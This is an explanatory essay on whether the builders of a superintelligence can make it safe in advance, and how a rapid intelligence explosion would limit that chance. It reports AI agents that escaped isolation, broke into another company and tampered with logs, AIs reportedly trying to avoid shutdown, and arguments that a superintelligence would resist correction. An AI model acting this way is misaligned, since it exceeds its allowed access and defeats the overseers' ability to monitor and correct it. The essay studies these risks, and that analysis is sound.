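# Can the builders of a superintelligence make it safe in advance, and what would a sudden intelligence explosion do to that chance?

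## What are a superintelligence, an intelligence explosion and the builders' advantage?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. None exists yet, so the people who set out to build one can choose its design, its tests and the rules around it in advance. The value of this head start depends on how they use it and on how quickly AI advances through the last stretch before superintelligence.

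A superintelligence outperforms people across domains, so a program that beats everyone only at chess does not qualify. Bostrom allows for several ways of doing this. The neuroscientist Christof Koch illustrated them in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review for Scientific American: a mind that works out general relativity in an hour where Einstein took a decade, a team of Einsteins, or a mind that simply thinks better. Koch added that it hardly matters for the risks which of these arrives, as long as the machine can outthink people.

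### The working vocabulary

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that packs years of advances into months or less. One example would be AI systems doing the research and, within a single spring, producing gains as large as those between the models of 2023 and 2026. AI systems would take over research work and produce better AI systems, which would then do still more of the research. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model back to work almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. To judge whether this feedback loop would speed up or fizzle out, researchers use growth models and some rather thin evidence.

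Bostrom uses "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call it fast, moderate or slow depending on how long it takes. A takeoff lasting a few days would be fast, and one lasting thirty years would be slow. The word's meaning has since shifted. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses it for the move towards fully automated AI research, which could happen well before any machine is superintelligent. The older meaning is more useful for judging how long builders would have, and it distinguishes takeoff from an intelligence explosion. Progress could accelerate sharply but stop before reaching superintelligence, or AI could reach superintelligence over decades without an explosion.

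Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write that the leading companies have yet to find a clear method for training models that reliably do this. Chan and colleagues describe a failure from 2026, when OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its AI agents a set of hacking exercises to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They then tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

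The isolation in that story was a safeguard, which is any measure meant to keep an AI system from doing serious harm. Other safeguards include alignment training, a monitoring program that flags suspicious behaviour to a person, and a company rule that only a human may approve the release of a model. Some safeguards shape what a system aims at, and others limit what it can do, partly in case the first kind has failed.

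As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and people still direct the research. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90% of the company's newly merged code. By Anthropic's own count, Claude "leads" 26% of research and development work, up from under 1% in February, which means it finishes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise and approve. People set the broad direction and make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop. No one has shown an acceleration that sustains itself. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. Progress does seem to have sped up somewhat. Pistillo and colleagues cite an assessment by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that AI systems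 are likely helping Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic has also announced that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A doubling is far slower than years of progress in months, but the early part of an explosion might look much the same. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes no consensus among researchers on whether progress will accelerate or plateau, and new data may not resolve the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

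### Wiener's slow operators and Good's docile machine

People have worried about controlling machines for almost as long as computers have existed. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a 1951 remark by Alan Turing, who imagined people keeping thinking machines "in a subservient position" by turning off the power at strategic moments. Turing thought that people would feel humbled even so, but he did not discuss whether they would know when to turn off the power.

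Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took up that difficulty in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He disputed the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. He pointed to the draughts-playing programs of his day, which adjusted their strategy by studying the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them.

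Wiener argued that to avert a disaster, people need both a means of stopping the machine and the knowledge that it should be stopped. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no feedback about the position of his limbs. People lack similar feedback when a machine handles its data faster than they can follow, and they may not know "until too late, when to turn it off". One of his examples is a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output. The owner could stop production at any time, but he may be bankrupt, with a warehouse of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have done so six months earlier.

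This does not require a superintelligence. Wiener said that machines may be faster than people at a task without being more intelligent, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. The speed gap he described is now ordinary in AI laboratories. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company shut the run down two and a half hours after that, which is a long time for a system working at machine speed.

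Both of Wiener's remedies apply before anyone switches the machine on. People's understanding of a machine has to keep pace with its performance. And if they cannot interfere efficiently once it is running, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they have put into it is the one they really want. Wiener doubted that correcting the machine afterwards would work, and so he made the case for advance preparation more than half a century before Bostrom.

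He also saw a problem with practising. A rehearsal has to be harmless, so it differs from the real event in the respect that matters most. Suppose that a military wants a learning machine to decide when to fire nuclear missiles. The machine needs experience, but enough experience of real nuclear war would probably wipe out humanity, so the trainers would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may learn to win on points even when that would destroy the country.

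The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. In his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he said that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

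The better-known version followed six years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

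People who quote the passage tend to drop that condition, as an article in Gizmodo points out. The article adds that they also leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good did not oppose building one. Someone had put the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes at 100,000 million pounds, and Good estimated that the machine would be worth more, "although the sign is uncertain".

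Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would appear within the twentieth century. It didn't, but that casts more doubt on his timing than on the loop itself. A larger problem is that his argument doesn't establish how fast the loop would run. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a machine that can design a better machine might still need ten years and a new factory to do it, and a succession of such steps would be fairly familiar progress. Chan and colleagues start the loop earlier than Good did, with systems that are good at AI research but need not surpass people at everything.

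Good hoped that the machine would explain how to control it, but people can rely on the explanation only if the machine is already docile, so its human builders must provide the first measure of control. Wiener doubted that it was even coherent to want a machine that is both intelligent and docile. He compared this to a master wanting a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and wrote that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

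### Bostrom's one advantage

Bostrom opened his book by comparing humans with gorillas. Humans are dominant because of a modest advantage in general intelligence, which language, technology and social organisation have compounded over generations. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. If machines came to surpass humans in general intelligence, the fate of humanity would similarly depend on the machines.

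Bostrom then explained where the comparison with gorillas fails: "We do have one advantage: we get to build the stuff." Gorillas had no say in what humans would be like, whereas people could in principle build a kind of superintelligence that protects human values. The builders' advantage is the opportunity for developers to take precautions before a superintelligence exists, because they decide how and when to make it. The abstract of Bostrom's book uses the phrase "we get to make the first move", which is a weaker claim because it leaves out the builders' influence over the superintelligence's goals and the environment it operates in.

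Bostrom is much less reassuring in the next few lines. He writes that controlling what a superintelligence would do, which he calls the control problem, looks quite difficult, and that "we will only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. This reasoning holds only if the system has aims that set it against correction and is strong enough to prevent it. People could switch off a weaker system with bad aims and try again. The warning therefore applies to what later writers call the first critical try, the first time a safeguard must hold against a system whose misbehaviour nobody could undo.

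Bostrom makes the same point with a fable about sparrows at the front of the book. A flock decides to find an owl egg and raise an owl to help with the nests. One sparrow asks whether they should learn to tame owls first, and the elder replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start there. The flock flies off to look for one, and the two or three sparrows who stay behind find it extremely hard to work out how to tame an owl, especially with none to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. He also writes in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

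### Three claims

Put together, these passages yield three claims, and each could turn out true or false without the others.

*Builders can prepare in advance.* They choose what a system learns from, where it runs, what it can reach and who may stop it, and they can make these choices before the system is able to resist. This is close to obvious for the first machine but doubtful for later ones, because people have this advantage only while they do the building. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The concern is already practical, since Claude writes nine-tenths of Anthropic's new code, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI agent inside a laboratory could influence how the company trains the next model.

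*Builders can rehearse on weaker systems.* An intermediate system is one too weak to do irreversible harm, so developers can try a safeguard on it, watch the safeguard fail and repair it. If this works, builders may have only one critical try, but they can practise many times before it. Unlike Bostrom's sparrows, who had no owl to practise on, today's builders have weaker AI systems to work with. The lessons may not carry over to a superintelligence, however, and Wiener's war game gives a reason for doubt.

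*A sudden intelligence explosion can defeat both.* Designing, testing and revising a safeguard takes time, and so does learning anything from an intermediate system. If several generations of AI arrive within months, developers may still be repairing a safeguard for one model when a model two generations later is already running. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought the explosion might surprise even the researchers who set it off, so developers may not know that it has begun. How much damage this does depends on the precaution. A decision that builders have already carried out and don't need to revise will hold at any speed of takeoff, but a safeguard that they must test again on each new model can fail if takeoff is too fast.

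## What can builders do beforehand that would be too late afterwards?

Bostrom's case for acting early depends on a difference between the time before a superintelligence exists and the time after. In numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. A superintelligence with goals that its builders did not want would resist correction, and would succeed.
2. Before it exists, nothing resists.
3. Some of the precautions that builders take in that earlier period still work once the superintelligence exists.
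4. So a precaution is worth more before the superintelligence exists than the same precaution would be afterwards.

The conclusion depends on Step 3, which is easy to overlook, because a precaution that has stopped working by the time it matters is no better than one that comes too late. People have disputed all three premises.

### Where the argument could fail

A superintelligence could have reason to resist changes to its goals even if it bore no malice. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, explains why through two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an agent as clever as Einstein could want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same intermediate goals useful, such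 as staying in existence, acquiring resources and keeping their final goals unchanged. The grass-counter would count less grass if people rewrote its goal, so it has a reason to stop them. Bostrom therefore thinks builders have only a limited time to give an AI friendly goals. According to *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016), Bostrom expects a superintelligence to resist new goals much as people resist brainwashing.

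One could reject this by denying orthogonality. Kant thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, a superintelligence might be benign whatever its builders did. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers leaned towards Hume's opposing view, that a perfectly rational being can want anything, but he wasn't certain. If Kant was right, builders would have less to fear but also less influence, because a system that reasons its way to its own values may discard the ones they gave it.

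Another approach accepts that an AI might have unwanted goals and tries to make it unwilling to fight for them. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from the research group Forethought, proposes training AIs to dislike gambles. A misaligned AI that wanted paperclips might then accept a modest payment rather than attempt a rebellion that could fail. This should work best on moderately capable AIs, because a much stronger one might be almost certain to succeed and so would hardly be gambling. If it did work on a superintelligence, people could keep correcting their mistakes after building it, so the head start would be useful but not essential.

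The claim that nothing resists beforehand is too strong. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, said in an interview with Persuasion that AIs have already tried to avoid being shut down. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. It is more defensible to say that, before a superintelligence exists, people can overcome whatever resistance they meet. Even that may be true only for a while, because a system might become able to prevent correction well before it surpasses people at everything. People would then have less time to make corrections than Bostrom's argument suggests, and they might not notice when that time ran out.

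Agar gives the best reason to expect a long window for fixing mistakes. He argues that agency, the ability to make plans about the world and carry them out, comes in degrees and that machines will acquire it slowly. Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. Early agents with bad goals would be clumsy, so people would catch them. If a cancer-research AI decided to give people cancer, its operators would notice when it began recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Agar expected "plenty of opportunities for do overs", and so far developers have corrected many generations of flawed models, as he predicted. But agents that can organise themselves and break into another company are far less clumsy than anything he described, and his argument depends on people noticing bad behaviour while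 they can still fix it.

The remaining premise, that early precautions last, worried Chalmers more. Builders might give the first capable AI values they approve of, and it might try to pass them on to its successors. But he could imagine a crisis in which saving the world required a powerful successor immediately, "with no time to get its values just right". If early choices about goals stop having an effect in this way, builders lose most of the advantage of acting early, though a decision not to build the system would keep its full effect. Safeguards that developers have tested only on weaker systems might also fail to hold on stronger ones.

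Another problem with the conclusion is that it compares a precaution with the same precaution taken later, when people who wait may have learned how to take a better one. Agar thinks the solution to the control problem will come from progress in AI, much as longer-range car batteries come from ordinary battery research, so delaying AI would delay the solution too. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) similarly argues that a pause would limit alignment researchers to testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time.

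As an invented example, suppose a precaution works 80% of the time on a system that doesn't resist, and never on one that does. If builders take it early, before the system can resist, it has an 80% chance of working. If there is a 50% chance that the finished superintelligence would resist, waiting cuts this to 40%. Even if people learn enough while waiting to raise the 80% to 90%, waiting gives only 45%. But if the chance of resistance is just 10%, then with the same learning, waiting gives 81%, slightly better than acting early. The case for acting first is strong if resistance is fairly likely, but it can fail if resistance is unlikely and people are learning quickly. Builders can often do both, taking a crude precaution now and a better one later.

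All of this assumes that a superintelligence will eventually arrive. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers and Bostrom rely on implausible assumptions about how fast self-improving machines would grow. If he is right, builders probably have longer than Chalmers or Bostrom feared, but they would still need to prepare before a superintelligence arrives.

### A threat that nobody designs

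A thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell helps show what is unusual about the builders' position. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), as retold in TIME's *Stuart Russell*, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity: "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years."

People who build a superintelligence have time to prepare for it, and they also have some influence over what it will be like. If humanity instead had decades of warning that aliens were coming, it could prepare defences and settle who should speak for it, but it would have no say in whether the aliens came, how many there were or what they wanted. It couldn't raise a few weaker aliens first to see how they behaved, or postpone the visit because preparations were running late. Bostrom hoped to use the builders' influence, in the words of his book's abstract, "to engineer initial conditions so as to make an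 intelligence explosion survivable".

### What the builders control

The most basic choice is whether to build the system, and when. Bostrom urges people to delay human-level AI until they have solved the control problem. Builders can't make that choice afterwards. They can delete a finished model, but only if no copy exists elsewhere and the model cannot prevent it. Delay also has a drawback, because people would have to wait for things such as cancer research, which Agar mentions.

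Builders also choose what a model learns from and which behaviour its training rewards. For example, they could train it to be risk-averse. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues for this partly on practical grounds, because risk aversion is a broad target and developers can reward it accurately. Once a model is strong enough to evade retraining, developers would need its cooperation to make the same change.

Developers can inspect, copy and roll back a model because it is stored as a large file of numbers. If a new version starts deceiving its users, its developers can take it out of service, restore last month's version and run experiments on a copy of the bad one to find out what went wrong. But these measures do nothing about copies that have reached computers the developers don't control.

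Developers also decide what a model can access. They might run a new coding agent on a machine with no internet connection and widen its access as they gather evidence about its behaviour. Cutting the connection later would limit further damage, but it wouldn't retrieve anything the agent had already sent out.

Builders also have some control over the order in which capabilities arrive. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, as Brundage reports it, is to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce the danger. A laboratory could apply this by making sure it has a reliable monitor for AI agents before it lets any agent train new models. Brundage finds the principle hard to disagree with but complains that Bostrom's book gives little insight into which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how. This is a serious gap because a tool that finds flaws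 in software can help an attacker as much as a defender.

Finally, people can agree on rules in advance. *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of an international treaty with separate provisions for training an AI and for running it. Training and running are distinct phases today, but a new algorithm could merge them, so the treaty's drafters would have to be ready to revise it. Rules like this are probably easier to accept before anyone has a finished system to lose. Afterwards, a company with a profitable model and a close rival has a strong reason to interpret them narrowly.

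### Chalmers on constraints from the start

Chalmers divided precautions into internal constraints, which shape the AI itself, and external constraints, which govern its relations with people. The simplest internal constraint is to build a system that answers questions or carries out specified tasks but has no goals of its own. He thought this might be a useful first step but expected it to be unstable in the long run, because people would eventually create systems with the full range of human abilities.

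Chalmers therefore put more weight on values. A system that values scientific progress will naturally build successors that value it too, so a choice made at the start could carry through to machines that no human designed. Some writers wanted a mathematical proof that an AI and all its descendants would stay benign. Chalmers thought it optimistic to expect such a proof for the first systems, but he considered it an ideal to aim for.

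Chalmers also suggested that builders could control the pace by giving the first capable systems a strong aversion to creating further systems. People would then have time to study each generation before deciding whether to permit the next, which might start with the same aversion. He called this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admitted that it was "very far from foolproof". Builders would have to instil the aversion beforehand, because it would be of little use once a successor was running. The plan would also fail if even one developer left the aversion out.

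As an external constraint, Chalmers proposed that builders start an AI in a simulated world and observe it in many environments before giving it direct access to the real one. The aim is to test the internal constraints while a failure would still be harmless.

His distinction between AIs with programmed values and AIs that come about through learning has become much more important since. Programmers who write an AI's utility function, the formula by which it scores outcomes, in effect control its values. If the AI comes about through learning, they don't directly control its final state and can influence only where it starts, how it learns and what happens to it along the way.

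### Do builders choose the goals of a trained model?

Early writers on the builders' advantage often assumed the easier case, in which builders can control an AI's motives or correct its code. Brundage wrote in 2015 that with a designed artifact such as AI, "we have control over its motivational system". Agar expected programmers to correct a misbehaving AI by rewriting "any offending lines of code", which parents cannot do for a teenager.

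A modern language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than lines of code written by engineers. In training, a procedure called gradient descent calculates how each weight should change to make the model's output slightly better on the training examples, adjusts all the weights, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, say that the result is "not something an engineer chose with purpose" but an answer that the procedure happened to find and that mostly works. They conclude that engineers who grow AIs they don't understand have far less ability to shape how those AIs behave.

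The developers don't dispute this description. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that his company sets the high-level conditions for a model's growth, but that the exact structure that emerges is unpredictable and hard to explain. He repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

The builders' advantage is limited because a developer may train for one goal and get another. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, started to call itself MechaHitler. Yudkowsky and Soares use the episode to illustrate how builders can push a model in one direction and get behaviour they never predicted. They concede that some AI mishaps are partly deliberate, so Grok is imperfect evidence about what training alone will do, but it does show that builders don't always get what they intended.

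Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave the main reply in a 2023 essay, *AI Is Easy to Control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argue that most people turn out reasonably well even though parents, teachers and employers cannot see or edit what goes on in a brain, and can only reward, punish and set an example. Developers can do much more with an AI, which Belrose and Pope call a "white box". Developers can read every internal value and calculate which changes to the weights would produce a desired change in behaviour. They control everything the model sees, and they can reset its memory after each experiment so that it never adapts to the experimenters. Belrose and Pope also argue that a secret plan to kill people would not survive training, because gradient descent would break up the circuitry behind it and reuse the parts for something that improved performance.

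Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) clarifies much of this dispute by dropping the phrase "white box" and stating two facts that both sides should accept. First, developers can view every weight in a model and change it by gradient descent, which nobody can do even to a mouse's brain. Second, if a model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana", whereas the engineers of an aeroplane that pitches left in thin air could probably explain the fault quickly.

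A 2024 demonstration by the research laboratory Transluce illustrates both facts. Language models of the time often answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had trained another AI to summarise the patterns in English. When the researchers asked the small model which number was bigger, some of the most active positions were associated with the September 11 attacks, with dates and with Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. They suppressed those activations, and the model gave the right answer.

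Yudkowsky tells the story in *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, another part of the book's supplement. He started applauding at the end, but he adds that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. The engineers who built Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could have explained exactly what every number in it meant. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers understand language models less than a thousandth as well, though they admit they didn't calculate that figure. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* describes a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what is going on in them.

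But control doesn't always require understanding. Martin Wattenberg, a researcher at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that a gardener can water a tomato plant and weed around it with no idea how the plant works. Farmers bred better crops for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Belrose and Pope are right that developers can shape a model in a similar way, with far more precision and many more attempts. But breeders can select only for traits they can observe. If two sets of goals lead to the same behaviour in every training example and every test, training gives developers no direct way to choose between them, and the difference may appear only later, when the model is more powerful or in a new situation. Reading the weights would help if somebody could recognise a goal in them. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, says it is developing ways to steer what a model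 learns from each piece of training data. This is still only an aim, but it would bring training closer to design.

Byrnes also objects that resetting a model after each experiment works because today's language models don't change their weights as they think. Human brains do change as people think, and he expects the most powerful future AIs to be more like people in this respect. An AI that changed permanently whenever it read the news would no longer be quite the system its developers had tested. Human brains also cast doubt on the claim that training removes secret plans, since a person can keep a hidden desire for years without it being overwritten. Belrose has answered that her argument doesn't need future AIs to resemble language models, as long as developers can optimise a system's internals directly. This answers the worry about architecture better than the worry about testing, because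 a test can still go out of date when the system changes, even if developers have direct access to its internals.

The objection therefore weakens the builders' advantage without removing it. Developers influence a model's goals by choosing how to train it, but they cannot yet confirm which goals they have produced. This limits their other choices less, because a company can keep a model off the internet, or decide not to build it, without understanding its weights.

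### Having the chance and taking it

In Russell's story, as TIME tells it, aliens give humanity decades of warning, and humanity responds only with an out-of-office message promising to write back later. Russell meant this to illustrate how people are building AI without thinking about the consequences.

Byrnes makes the same distinction in his reply to Belrose and Pope. Even if controlling AI had an easy technical solution, he would still think a catastrophic takeover likely, because people might not apply it. Someone who badly wants to win a war or make a fortune may build an AI that pursues the same goal just as intensely. Others will build one because they trust a safeguard that doesn't work, and a few will do so to see what happens. So even if the most careful developer has a builders' advantage, humanity as a whole may not, because its safety also depends on the least careful developer.

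Staffing and spending give a rough idea of how far people have used the opportunity to prepare. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 the effort to understand the insides of AI models had about 0.1% as many people as the effort to make models more capable, and 0.01% as much money. They think the whole enterprise should stop, which may have influenced their guesses, and this research is only one kind of precaution. About a decade earlier, they had told a large philanthropic foundation that it should spend a billion dollars on such research if it could find a way, but it didn't.

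## How much time would an intelligence explosion leave for precautions?

Money and staff do little good if a superintelligence arrives before people can finish preparing for it. Bostrom approached the question of time by asking how quickly a machine would improve on its way from roughly human level to superintelligence. He wrote the answer as a fraction:

*rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

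Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that engineers and the system itself put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a laboratory doubles its effort, it progresses twice as fast when the problems stay equally hard, and at the same pace as before when they become twice as hard.

This is true by definition, so it can't show by itself that a takeoff would be fast. It also requires a unit of intelligence, and nobody has a good one. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the same programs have improved exponentially if one measures their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

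Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. In a slow takeoff, people could take most of the measures they take with other technologies, such as training specialists, passing laws, and amending the laws that turn out badly. In a moderate one, they would have to rely mainly on what they already had. A company could switch on a monitoring system it had already tested, but governments would struggle to negotiate a treaty from scratch. A fast takeoff would leave time for little more than carrying out an existing plan, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and only if somebody noticed soon enough. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, said in an AXRP interview, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), that if a fast explosion is likely, people may need to prepare beforehand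 for anything they want to happen after it.

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he didn't rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, gives his two reasons. First, once much of the effort to improve a system came from the system itself, a point he called the crossover, each gain in intelligence would add to the effort behind the next, so optimization power would rise sharply. Second, the system's recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, would probably fall. For example, a machine that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb the internet, and its owners could buy it more hardware.

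The second reason is weaker now than when Bostrom gave it. Readers who commented on *Superintelligence 6* asked why a machine able to read at superhuman speed wouldn't have read most of the internet already, while it was still learning to read. Developers do now train language models on internet text from the start. Chan and colleagues expect that, after 2028, the internet won't supply new data fast enough to keep AI improving even at today's pace. Bostrom's argument for a fast intelligence explosion therefore depends mostly on the crossover, and one commenter complained that he never said how large the increase in effort would be or when it would come.

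### The loop in AI research

Chan and colleagues describe how a crossover could happen through software alone. A company gives its AI systems research work that people used to do, and because it can run many copies at once, its research workforce grows. The larger workforce finds improvements, such as a training method that needs fewer calculations or a better way of producing practice data. The company uses them to build a more capable system or to run the existing one with less computing power. It now has more or better researchers on the same chips, and they start looking for the next improvements.

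The workforce of AI researchers could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes that systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power than today's systems do. They may need more, but even if they needed a hundred times as much, the equivalent of 200,000 researchers would remain.

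More researchers speed up progress only if they outpace the growing difficulty of the work. Chan and colleagues model this with an equation from the economics of innovation:

*dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ*

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the software improves. Once AI systems do all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A raised to the power λ − β.

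The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the one before.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Across the three, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the time in which better software now doubles the efficiency of training. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the ninth about two weeks. After the ninth doubling, 17 months have passed and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the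 start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

If the same series continues forever, its infinitely many doublings all fit within about 19 months, so the model reaches infinite progress less than two months after a tenfold pace. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that infinite progress is impossible, and that economists have validated such models only against growth of a few per cent a year. The 17-month figure is not a forecast, but the calculation makes it plausible that, with r at these levels and no other obstacle, builders would have a year or two between full automation and a pace they couldn't follow.

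The estimates of r are uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers, which could make their estimates too high or too low. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years, and some of the gains they credit to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after initial training, which would make the true r higher.

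The λ of 1.40 is also odd, since it would mean that twice as many researchers achieve well over twice as much. As Ord notes, the growth theory behind these models keeps λ at 1 or below, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r at about 1.39 would only stretch the tenfold rise from 17 months to about 23, but an r below 1 would mean no explosion at all.

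### Four kinds of friction

Diminishing returns, which r measures, are the first of four frictions that Chan and colleagues identify. The second is a shortage of computing power (compute) and data. Automated researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms wouldn't solve the problem by themselves, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

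Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Researchers may learn little about a large model by testing one a thousand times smaller, but they already extrapolate from very small models in some cases and could get better at it. The data problem varies by subject. In mathematics and coding, a model can practise on problems whose answers a computer checks within seconds, but in biology it may have to wait for cells to grow.

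Tasks that are hard to automate could also delay the rest of the work. If a tenth of the work on a project needs a person and AI does everything else instantly, the project will take a tenth of the original time. Improving the AI further won't shorten it until somebody automates part of the remaining tenth. A theoretical model by Davidson and colleagues allows an explosion despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. There is no good evidence about which tasks will remain hard to automate.

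Finally, some steps take a long time however many researchers a company has. A training run can last three months or more. Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving the same model repeatedly instead of training a new one from scratch, and more efficient training would get them to a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues don't know how much either method can shorten the wait, and they have no direct evidence on how much these delays would slow an explosion.

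### Why generation time matters

Ord thinks growth models have neglected this last kind of delay. The equation above treats AI as improving continuously, but a better system can't help with research until the company has built it, so improvement comes in steps. The length of one step is the generation time. He compares this to the feedback howl between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. People barely notice steps that short, but steps in AI research can last months.

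Generation time determines whether the most extreme kind of growth is possible in principle. In the continuous model with r above 1, capability passes every finite level by a certain date. But if no round of the loop can take less than a month, AI systems will have completed only a finite number of rounds by any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability will still be finite, even if every round multiplies it by a million.

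A vertical asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough to keep the total finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a month, and so on, add up to two months. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so they never produce an asymptote. If the total is finite, even adding the same fixed amount of capability each round is enough.

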